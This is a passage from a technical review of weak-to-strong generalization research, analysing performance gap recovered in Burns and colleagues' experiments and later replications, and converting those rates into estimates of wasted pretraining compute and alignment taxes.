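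Pretraining compute is a more convenient unit. To use it, one finds a smaller model that was trained on ground-truth labels and scores the same as the student. The student's pretraining compute minus the smaller model's is the amount that weak supervision wasted.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, using an auxiliary confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. They report that the student reached close to GPT-3.5-level performance on the language tasks. The performance lost to weak supervision was therefore about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

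The image experiment gives another match. The ViT-B/8 student trained on AlexNet's labels scored 64.2%, and the ResNet-50 trained on the true categories scored 63.7%. That difference is about the size of the sampling error, so weak supervision reduced the ViT-B/8 to roughly the level of a ResNet-50. Burns and colleagues don't report how much computation the two networks needed. If, for illustration, the ViT-B/8 had needed ten times as much as the ResNet-50, weak supervision would have wasted about nine-tenths of that computation.

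With a series of models, one can calculate the loss more precisely. Suppose, again only for illustration, that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 5 points of accuracy for models trained on ground-truth labels. The supervisor used 1 unit of compute and scores 65%. The strong model used 10,000 units, four tenfold steps more, so its ceiling is 85%. If PGR is 80%, the student scores 81%, which is 16 points, or 3.2 tenfold steps, above the supervisor. It therefore matches a model trained on ground-truth labels with 10^3.2 units, or about 1,600, which is about a sixth of the strong model's compute. If PGR is 50%, the student scores 75% and matches a model that used 100 units, a hundredth of the strong model's compute.

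The general rule under this assumption is simple. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold step, and the supervisor lies on the same line, then

tenfold steps lost = (1 − PGR) × tenfold steps between supervisor and strong model.

The table gives the factor by which weak supervision reduces the strong model's effective pretraining compute. All of the figures come from the formula, not from measurements.

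| Compute gap between supervisor and strong model | PGR 80% | PGR 50% | PGR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 10,000,000 times | 25 | 3,200 | 400,000 |

The bottom row covers seven tenfold steps, the full range of model sizes that Burns and colleagues used. Within each column, PGR is constant and waste increases with the gap between supervisor and student. A recovery rate that means little waste for a slightly superhuman system could mean enormous waste for a far more capable one.

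Real accuracy curves flatten as a task gets close to solved, and the same shortfall then converts to a much larger factor of compute. A shortfall of 3 points corresponds to a factor of 4 if each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, and to a factor of 1,000 if it adds only 1 point. On an easy task, a developer might therefore calculate a huge loss of compute from a difference in accuracy that no customer would notice.

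The third premise looks strong if we take the conversion at face value. At a PGR of 80% and a 10,000-fold gap, about 84% of the pretraining compute is wasted. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as GPT-3, so lost performance would cost developers more than everything else they pay for alignment. A smaller model with the same performance would also usually be cheaper to run, so the developer would pay extra for each use as well.

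Making the strong model bigger to win back the loss takes even more compute, because the added compute is subject to the same loss. If PGR stays at 80%, the gap must grow from four tenfold steps to five for the student to reach the old ceiling, which takes ten times the compute instead of 6.3 times. At a PGR of 50%, the gap must grow to eight steps, which takes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. On the chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew, and where that happens these figures are too low.

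But the missing baseline also affects the conversion. The smaller matching model was trained on ground-truth labels too, and nobody has those labels for work beyond human ability, whatever the model's size. A rival therefore can't undercut the careful company by selling the smaller model. The conversion measures how much of an investment in size the developer fails to use. That could influence developers, but it wouldn't necessarily tempt them to skip alignment. They might decide not to build a larger model, or use it only on tasks where a machine can check the results.

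The conversion also treats weak-to-strong generalization as the only method available. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike considers how several methods might together cover systems up to about four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level. He thinks plain fine-tuning on weak labels might cover only one order of magnitude. Another one or two should come from people's ability to judge better work than they can produce. With InstructGPT, his team had found a gap of two to three orders of magnitude between what its labellers could write and what they could evaluate. Scalable oversight would cover the remaining one or two.

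Under the straight-line assumption, covering one step out of four is a PGR of 25%, which by itself would mean a thousandfold loss. According to Leike, the other methods close most or all of the gap, so the final loss could be small. He calls the four-step figure a rough educated guess and pretraining compute a "pretty imperfect proxy" for ability. Still, his calculation shows that an estimate based on one method's PGR can greatly overstate what a developer using several methods would lose.

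### Alignment research and the hundredfold tax

Even a very large performance loss doesn't always influence developers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. In his view, everyone benefits when AI is better aligned, so developers should share the results freely rather than compete over them. The remaining question is whether the research is affordable, and he considers two scenarios.

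In one, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. In the example, a tenfold tax raises the cost of this work from 1% of a new model's development budget to 11%. A hundredfold tax would raise it to 101%, doubling the cost of the model, so a tax that large is plausible only if the work is much cheaper to begin with. If the work cost 0.1% of the budget before the tax, a hundredfold tax would raise it to 10.1%.

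Leike adds the condition that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation than for the current one, or the taxes will compound. For example, if the tax starts at tenfold and doubles with each generation, the work takes 11% of the budget, then 21%, 41% and 81%. The conversion into compute gives a reason to worry about this condition, because if PGR stays constant while models move further away from their human supervisors, the loss grows with every generation.

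In the other scenario, a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for all later systems. Then the tax matters only if it pushes the total cost above what humanity can raise in time. Leike concludes that unless the cost before tax is already very close to that limit, lowering the tax mostly saves money. This is too strong for the taxes he has in mind. Suppose the limit is $50 billion. Research that costs $100 million before tax stays affordable at $1.1 billion after a tenfold tax and $10.1 billion after a hundredfold one. But research that costs $5 billion, a tenth of the limit, comes to $55 billion after a tenfold tax. A tenfold tax makes the research unaffordable whenever the cost before tax is between one eleventh of the limit and the limit.

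Delay remains a problem in both scenarios. Leike writes that if alignment research falls behind the growth in AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate.

His argument also assumes that more computation can make up for lost performance. In research, this works if the system can produce many ideas and somebody can recognise the good ones. Leike's example is weak-to-strong generalization, which he says he probably wouldn't have come up with, though the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing once Burns proposed it. Anthropic similarly suggests that its agents' many cheap experiments might make up for their weaker sense of which ideas are promising. It expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Evaluation was unusually easy for its agents because a server returned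 a PGR score for each idea they tried. Calculating that score requires ground-truth labels, which researchers who study the alignment of superhuman systems would not have.

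## Recovery rates in the first experiments

The amount of compute that weak supervision wastes depends heavily on performance gap recovered (PGR), and Burns and colleagues published the first measurements of it in December 2023. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It usually recovered about a tenth on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align assistants.

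### Models and tasks

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size, and the smallest was pretrained with roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not in this family, so "GPT-2-level" refers to a supervisor's capability rather than naming the model.

The 22 language datasets range from sentiment in tweets to moral judgement, such as whether an excuse is valid. A pretrained language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. The team replaced that layer with one that has two outputs, for yes and no, and fine-tuned each model for two passes through the data.

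The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to write the best next move. The team used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisors, another 50,000 to train the students and 5,000 for testing. Every model had already seen chess games in pretraining, played by people with an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on results) of at least 1800. The players in those games often didn't choose the best move. Each puzzle has many possible answers, so guessing scores far below the 50% it scores on the language tasks.

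For reward modelling, the team used people's comparisons of possible ChatGPT answers, from the same data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model has to predict which answer the person preferred. Test accuracies lie between about 60% and 72%, even for models trained on ground-truth labels, perhaps because people often disagree about which answer is better.

The team checked students against ground-truth labels many times while developing their methods, which could have favoured methods that happen to suit these datasets. As a precaution, they tuned the methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, and held out GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets.

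### Plain fine-tuning

Students did better than their supervisors for almost every combination of student and supervisor size. Both the share of the performance gap they recovered and the effect of using a larger student depended on the task.

| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language (median of 22 tasks) | Above 20% even across the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
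| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. For a GPT-4 student, PGR was about 50% with a GPT-2-level supervisor and about 25% with the smallest supervisor.

A rising PGR is an improvement, but the loss in accuracy can still grow. Suppose a supervisor scores 65%. A student with a ceiling of 75% and a PGR of 30% falls 7 points short of its ceiling, while a larger student with a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 50% falls 12.5 points short. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling doubles, the unrecovered share has to halve to keep the shortfall the same.

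On chess, student accuracy levelled off as model size increased, and with the smallest supervisors it hardly changed at all. A developer who paid for a larger student would then gain little or no accuracy. Flat accuracy alone makes PGR fall as the ceiling rises. In an invented example where the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and every student solves 32%, PGR is 40% for a student with a ceiling of 50% and 20% for one with a ceiling of 80%.

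In reward modelling, PGR was low even when supervisor and student were close in size. All the accuracies lie within about 12 points of each other, so a PGR of 10% is an improvement of at most about 1.2 points over the supervisor. With gaps this small, any single PGR is very uncertain. But PGR stayed low across many pairs of models, which random error in the scores would not explain.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

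Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones, often after several passes through the data. In these experiments, students could get worse during the first pass, before they had seen any example twice. They were learning the pattern in their supervisor's errors. That pattern also applies to new items, so they made the same errors on the test set.

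On reward modelling, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but often began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data when they were far apart. Stopping each student at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, though this slightly overstates the gain because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

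Burns and colleagues used held-back weak labels to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by only about 5 points over training to the end, compared with the 15 points that perfect stopping would have gained. The held-back labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so the student gets better at predicting them while it is learning those errors, and training continues.

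*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early. It derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's classification error and concludes that the model should not be trained too much on weak labels. It also concludes that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

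A developer with some ground-truth labels could use them to decide when to stop training the student. For reward modelling this might take many labels, because five points of PGR on a gap of at most 12 points is at most 0.6 points of accuracy. At an accuracy near 65%, reducing the sampling error to 0.3 points takes about 25,000 labelled comparisons, or fewer if the developer tests every version of the student on the same ones. A developer who could collect that many correct labels might do better to train on them.

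### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful method in the paper changes what the student trains towards. Plain fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, a standard loss that is lowest when the student's probability matches the label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy term, which compares the student's probability with the student's own verdict:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's verdict)

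The verdict is the student's probability rounded to 1 or 0, and α sets how much it counts. Training on this loss is the same as training on a single mixed label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's verdict

The SciQ answer "acid snow" is wrong but has a weak label of 0.7. Suppose the student gives it a 20% chance of being correct, which rounds to 0. For the largest students, Burns and colleagues set α, the weight on the student's rounded prediction, to 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. This makes the student slightly more sure that the answer is wrong. For the other students, α was 0.5, which gives a target of 0.35. That moves the student a little towards the weak label, but it still judges the answer wrong.

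The method also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the supervisor correctly gives a wrong answer a low probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, the target with α at 0.75 is 82.5%, and the student keeps its error. So the method helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. This is why it matters that α starts at 0 and reaches its full value after the first fifth of training, because the student first learns the task from the weak labels. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and from then on the student's answer outweighs the supervisor's even when the supervisor is completely certain.

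With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points of PGR to plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 points to training with the confidence loss.

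In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues place the resulting GPT-4 student between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, a little lower than the paper does. Even with a PGR of nearly 80%, the student may therefore have lost more than one model generation of performance.

The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, presumably because their own predictions were not much better than their supervisor's. It also helped little or hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on ground-truth labels.

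Another limit is the rounding. A student could lower its loss by giving every item the same verdict. To prevent this, the team set the cut-off so that exactly half of the items in each batch counted as "yes". This suits their datasets, which they had balanced the same way using the ground-truth labels. A developer looking for security flaws in a superhuman model's code would not know what share of the programs have one. If one program in fifty has a flaw, a rule that flags half of them raises at least 24 false alarms per 50 programs. When the classes are unbalanced, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the weak supervisor's predictions. That estimate inherits the supervisor's errors, so the method may do worse on rare flaws than on balanced tests. However, balancing the verdicts made a large difference in only a few of their settings.

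The method is also practical only when there are few possible answers, which excludes chess moves and written text in general. Reward modelling has only two possible answers, but the method didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data either.

The team also tried about ten other methods for weak supervision, most of which did not help. Training on only the 5 to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. Several standard methods of preventing overfitting brought no significant improvement, nor did averaging the student's parameters over training. The team did not fully tune these methods, so some may work better than the results suggest.

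### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess puzzles, students recovered a much larger share of small performance gaps than of large ones, which suggests crossing a large gap in several steps. An earlier version of this idea was for people to align a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested the stepwise approach by having the supervisor label puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for an even larger one. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

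Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy now kept rising with size instead of levelling off. Preliminary experiments showed only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. The paper's explanation is that PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was nothing to gain from smaller steps.

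A simple calculation suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because bootstrapping should help even when PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose three successively larger models have ceilings 10, 20 and 30 points above the supervisor, and each recovers 40% of the gap between the model that labelled its data and its own ceiling. The first gains 4 points. The second starts 16 points below its ceiling and gains 6.4, and the third starts 19.6 points below and gains 7.8. The final student is 18.2 points above the original supervisor, a PGR of 61%. Training the largest model directly on the supervisor's labels at 40% PGR would gain only 12 points.

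With a PGR of 10% at each step, the same calculation gives 19% in total. On reward modelling that would be an extra point of accuracy at most, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss. The calculation may also overestimate the total, because it treats an intermediate student as an ordinary supervisor with the same accuracy, but part of what that student learned is the first supervisor's errors. If those errors pass from one model to the next, each step recovers less than the calculation assumes. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that future work check whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", where models get worse by training on other models' output.

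Bootstrapping appears to require fairly few extra resources during development. If each model uses ten times the pretraining compute of the one before, two intermediate models together need 11% as much as the final one, and a developer may already have them from earlier generations. The extra puzzles did not need correct labels.

### Generative fine-tuning for reward models

Reward modelling may be hard for a base model because pretraining does not train it to judge which of two answers a person would prefer. The model may have the relevant knowledge without it being prominent. Burns and colleagues tried to make this knowledge more prominent by training the model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the answers that people had ranked worst, before training it on the weak labels. This extra step did not use the rankings, so it needs no ground-truth labels.

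The extra training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 10% to roughly 20 to 30%, measured against a ceiling model that had the same training. Also stopping training at the best point according to the ground-truth labels raised PGR to about 30 to 40%, comparable to the results on the other tasks. No supervisor could stop that way in practice, so 20 to 30% is the better estimate of what the method recovers.

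Even the lower range may be somewhat high. Some of the answers in the conversations came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what good answers look like from sources that a superhuman system would not have. The team suggests repeating the experiment with answers from weaker models only.

An experiment on some of the language tasks suggests that fine-tuning on weak labels can also make a model's knowledge easier to reach. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. A probe trained with ground-truth labels on a base model's activations scored 72% on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. A probe trained with ground-truth labels on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels scored 78%.

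The probe also scored noticeably higher than the weakly supervised student. So the student's activations contained more information about the right answers than its outputs did, and part of its shortfall arose in producing outputs from those activations. A developer might recover that part with a small number of correct labels, although the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.

### Correct labels on easy problems only

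Human supervisors may judge easy cases well and hard ones badly, in which case a developer could train only on the easy cases. Burns and colleagues tested this with ground-truth labels, so any loss comes from the choice of examples and not from label errors.

Lichess gives each puzzle an Elo rating based on how often people solve it. The team fine-tuned models on thousands of correctly labelled puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. On the full range of test puzzles, the models generally did better than they had before fine-tuning, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, however, they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

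The language results were better. The team had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier, then trained models only on the easiest 30% or 50%. In these preliminary results, the models' accuracy improved faster with size than it did under weak supervision. But GPT-4's difficulty ratings were unreliable. It tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context may make them easier for small models. Any hard questions in the "easy" set would have given the models more help than the team intended.

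Mistakes in the labels are only one source of loss. If people can label only the easy part of a task, a student model may fall short on the rest even when every label is right.

### The rates as lost compute

The table applies the straight-line conversion to a supervisor and a strong model four tenfold steps apart in pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues give this as an example of the largest gap their plan for aligning the first superhuman systems might need to bridge. They didn't measure all of these rates at that gap, so the last column is only a rough guide. Chess is missing because its PGR varied too much with the size of the gap.

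| Task and method | PGR | Tenfold steps lost | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, confidence loss | 80% | 0.8 | 6 times |
| Language, plain fine-tuning | 50% | 2 | 100 times |
| Reward modelling, generative fine-tuning | 20–30% | 2.8–3.2 | 600 to 1,600 times |
| Reward modelling, plain fine-tuning | 10% | 3.6 | 4,000 times |

Reward models recovered the least of the performance gap, and they matter most for current practice because RLHF depends on them. The plain fine-tuning row understates the recovery to expect in RLHF, though, because developers normally start a reward model from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, which resembles the generative fine-tuning step. The 20 to 30% row is therefore the fairer comparison.

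The same loss looks much smaller when measured in accuracy. Reward-model accuracy rose by less than two points for each tenfold increase in compute, so losing the equivalent of 3.6 such increases lowers accuracy by about six points at most. The harm to an assistant would depend on how heavily developers optimize against the reward model, which the team did not test.

Burns and colleagues also weakened the paper's main conclusion. In December 2023 they wrote that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work, but in the version for a 2024 machine learning conference they replaced "will likely" with "may". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the reward-modelling result comes from a single private dataset and is based only on the reward model's accuracy.

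Burns and colleagues also leave open why reward modelling does so much worse than the language tasks. The right answer may be less prominent in a base model for reward modelling, and the gain from generative fine-tuning supports this. Without a tested explanation, a developer with a new task can't tell beforehand whether to expect a PGR nearer 80% or nearer 10%, or which method will work best. The confidence loss worked on language but failed on reward modelling, and the team needed ground-truth labels to learn this.

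## Replications on open models and other tasks

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the first experiments exactly, because Burns and colleagues used unreleased models and, for reward modelling, private data. Other teams have since run similar experiments on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on tasks such as spotting unsafe requests and solving maths problems. Students still usually beat their supervisors when the supervisor labels the kind of material it learned from. But the share of the performance gap they recover varies widely, and falls close to zero in several experiments where the supervisor labels unfamiliar material.

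### The language tasks

The closest replication comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open language models. Its researchers used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. They trained on the 22 language datasets from the first paper, one of them in two versions, and two more, for a total of 25. On four of these, every model had a ROC AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

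This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models, or on taking both models from one family, since Alibaba developed the supervisor and Meta the student. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because EleutherAI charts the PGR for each dataset but gives no average. Its PGRs also use ROC AUC rather than accuracy, and its standard training already included the auxiliary confidence loss with α at 0.5. EleutherAI also fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and a student that can change less may copy fewer of its supervisor's errors.

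EleutherAI also compared the confidence loss with the standard loss. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). The number of wins alone looks like stronger evidence, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. But the tests also account for the size of each difference, so the confidence loss's deficits on some of the other five datasets were probably large compared with its gains. A developer who adopted the method at this scale could gain a little on most tasks and lose more on a few.

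The weak result is consistent with the findings of Burns and colleagues, who saw the large benefit with a GPT-4 student and a tiny supervisor. To compare its models with theirs, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. Under those assumptions, EleutherAI's student used about 256 times as much pretraining compute as its supervisor, a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with seven in the most striking original result. Burns and colleagues also found little effect from the confidence loss at gaps as small as EleutherAI's.

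EleutherAI's other additions mostly failed. The researchers had the trained student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Rewarding the student for confidence without rounding its predictions didn't help, and neither did training it only on items it was unsure about. The researchers also fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activations and used them to make predictions, relabel the data, or discard the 10% of items where the classifier and the weak label disagreed most. These methods beat the ordinary student on some datasets but did badly on many.

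EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That explanation works only where the student comes close to the ceiling, because a much higher ceiling would show that the same model can do more with correct labels. EleutherAI also points out that a developer needs "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision" to check which way a model has generalized. Collecting that signal would be part of the development tax.

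Jeon and colleagues tested two more pairs of open models on Amazon product reviews, using plain fine-tuning and a supervisor trained on similar reviews. When Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, the supervisor scored 69.7%, the student 70.2% and the ceiling 71.3%, a PGR of 31%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 67.7%, 68.6% and 69.4%, a PGR of 53%. In both pairs the gap between supervisor and ceiling is under two points, so an error of half a point in the student's score would move the PGR by about 30 percentage points. Lang and colleagues had found PGRs of 21% to 46% with a Qwen-14B student on science questions and reading comprehension. Plain fine-tuning on open models therefore often recovers between a fifth and a half of the gap on such tasks, much as in the original experiments, although Guo and Yang's students sometimes did far worse than their supervisors.

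### The image experiment, repeated

Jeon and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which AlexNet labels ordinary photographs for newer networks. With the DINO ResNet-50 as the student, they found a PGR of 74%, give or take 6 points over five random splits of the data, compared with the 58% Burns and colleagues had found. The supervisor and the ceiling scored within half a point of the original figures. The student scored about 1.3 points higher than in the original, which added 16 points to PGR because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is under 8 points.

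With the larger ViT-B/8, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of 61% instead of the original 42%. The team had retrained AlexNet's final layer, so the supervisor was slightly different. They also searched for the best learning rate and training length in each experiment, which may explain part of the improvement. Carefully repeating a simple experiment can therefore shift PGR by 15 to 20 points, so a difference of that size between two papers' methods may come from the details of training.

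Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained many more pairs of image classifiers in *Vision Superalignment*. They write that their method surpasses fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets, but this is not evidence of a PGR above 1, because in most of their experiments, including the ones behind this claim, the student learns from correct labels as well as the supervisor's predictions. On ImageNet, for example, a ViT-B network scored 83.53% when it learned from correct labels alone and 83.86% when it also learned from a ResNet-50's predictions. This shows that a weaker model's predictions can slightly improve a student trained on correct labels, but not how well the student would do without those labels.

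The team also ran some experiments with the supervisor's predictions alone. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 supervisor scored 80.36% and the ViT-B student scored 82.32% with a standard loss, a PGR of 62% by the usual formula. The same calculation gives 53% on photographs of plants and animals, and between 48% and 84% for five pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The pair with the widest gap had the lowest PGR, and its student finished 7.1 points below the student's ceiling.

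These rates are probably too high to compare with the others. The supervisor seems to label the same pictures it was trained on, as is usual in this kind of image research. Burns and colleagues avoided this because it makes the labels unusually accurate. The CIFAR-100 networks also appear to start without pretraining, so the larger network has no hidden knowledge for the supervisor to bring out. It may simply learn better from the same pictures.

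### Supervisors on unfamiliar material

In the original protocol, the supervisor makes mistakes, but never because the material is unfamiliar. Jeon and colleagues argue that human supervisors will sometimes make mistakes for this reason, as when a radiologist misreads scans from an unfamiliar type of machine.

They tested this in the experiment with corrupted photographs, where the students did worse than their supervisor, AlexNet, on 11 of 19 corruptions. The students and the ceiling models were trained and tested on corrupted photographs, so the corruptions were unfamiliar only to AlexNet. The count of 11 comes from averaging the results of two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions with AlexNet unchanged, and for 14 when the team retrained its final layer from five random starting points.

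How much performance the students lost matters more than the number of negative results. The table shows some of the results for the unchanged AlexNet and the ResNet-50. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the shortfall, in points, is calculated from the other columns.

| Photographs | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3 | 64.0 | 74% | 2.0 |
| Altered colour saturation | 45.7 | 59.7 | 44% | 7.8 |
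| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 10% | 13.9 |
| Altered contrast | 9.2 | 52.0 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Impulse noise | 4.2 | 37.1 | −2% | 33.5 |
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9% | 22.1 |

The student recovered practically none of the gap with either altered contrast or impulse noise. Altered contrast still counts as a success for weak-to-strong generalization because its PGR is positive, even though the student lost almost 42 points. Impulse noise counts as a failure, although the student was less than a point below its supervisor. Even in the version with 14 negative results, no student fell more than 1.8 points below its supervisor.

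The collapse also appeared with changes in the data that occur in practice. Jeon and colleagues used photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, tissue slides from other hospitals and satellite images from other years. Averaged over the three, the AlexNet supervisor scored 45.6%, the ViT-B/8 student 46.8% and the ceiling 81.2%. The team reports an average PGR of 1.8%, compared with about 60% for the same two networks on familiar photographs. The best method they tried, which combines several supervisors, raised the average PGR to 19%.

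Language models did better. When the reviewers were not in the supervisor's training data, PGR fell from 31% to 11% for the Llama pair and from 53% to 30% for the Qwen pair. The true drop may be larger, because the students had more training data in the unfamiliar setting. A larger student, Qwen2.5-14B, recovered 50% of the gap with the same supervisor.

In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on Indian medical exam questions and then labelled questions from an American exam. It got 25.7% right, which is close to guessing if each question has four options. Trained on those labels, a 7-billion-parameter medical model and a 70-billion-parameter one both recovered about 18% of the gap. The smaller one finished 1.6 points below its ceiling and the larger one 8.8 points below, so the same recovery rate again came with a much larger loss for the stronger model.

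These results matter for supervising superhuman systems because much of their most valuable work would be new. A person who learned to review ordinary software might have to judge a program built on a design that no engineer has used. Their labels would be worse than usual, and Jeon's evidence suggests that the student would also recover a smaller share of the performance gap. A developer who expected to recover half of the gap, based on results from the original protocol, would be assuming that the supervisors' experience covers the work. Small changes may do limited damage, as with the reviews, but in the image experiments even a change in colour saturation cut PGR from 74% to 44%.

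### When the mix of cases changes

The unfamiliar material can also be the same kind of data in different proportions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this case. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model can do well by looking at the background but may mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Liu and colleagues call such unusual cases the minority group.

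They derive the errors of supervisor and student in a simplified model. In the easiest case, the student has a very large set of weakly labelled examples, and the two models represent the difference between typical and unusual cases in entirely different ways. Leaving out a factor that both errors share, the formulas become:

supervisor's error = p + (t − a)² × M

student's error = 1 + (b − a)² × M

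Here a is the minority share in the supervisor's training data, b is the minority share in the student's, and t is the minority share in the test data. M measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation, and p, which is at least 2, measures how inefficiently the supervisor represents the task. The student's error depends on whether b equals a, not on t, because the supervisor's group-related errors average out for the student only when both models' training data have the same mix of groups.

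Suppose p is 5, M is 100, and unusual cases make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 50% of the test data. The supervisor's error is 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 6. If the student's data also contain 40% unusual cases, its error is 1. If they contain only 10%, its error is 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 10, which is worse than the supervisor's. With a ceiling error close to 0, PGR is 83% in the first case and −67% in the second. More weak labels would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

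Liu and colleagues tested the pattern on four datasets, using ten pairs drawn from five pretrained image networks. In one dataset, of bird photographs, only 5% of the training pictures show a bird against the unexpected background. When the supervisor had learned from data with few unusual cases, students outperformed it on all four datasets as long as their own data had equally few. Their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. Here it created a mismatch with the supervisor, which was unchanged.

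Liu and colleagues measured the student's gain over its supervisor in points of accuracy. They did not measure it against a ceiling, so there is no PGR to compare with the original rates. The result is still relevant to choosing data, since a developer may want to train a model on many rare, dangerous cases, while human reviewers have mostly seen typical ones. On this evidence, the reviewers' labels for such a dataset could be less useful than their labels for an ordinary one.

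### Preferences, safety and toxicity

Reward modelling had the lowest recovery in the first paper, at about 10% with plain fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar purpose on public data. Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted which of two answers people would prefer, and Qwen2.5-7B learned from its predictions through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without training a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the finished models' answers, and each model's score is the share of comparisons it won.

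| Supervisor learned from | Student trained and tested on | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 23% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 67.0 | 22% |
| Summaries | Human-like conversation | 57.5 | 67.9 | 83.0 | 41% |

All three rates are above 10%, and two are close to the 20 to 30% that Burns and colleagues reached by first training their models on the text of the conversations. But the harmlessness tests used 1,000 examples, so at a win rate near 60% the sampling error is about 1.5 points, or more than 20 points of PGR when the gap is 7 points. A single such test could barely distinguish a PGR of 22% from zero. It also cannot show that a supervisor trained on helpfulness does as well as one trained on harmlessness, especially since the helpfulness supervisor's students had three times as much training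 data.

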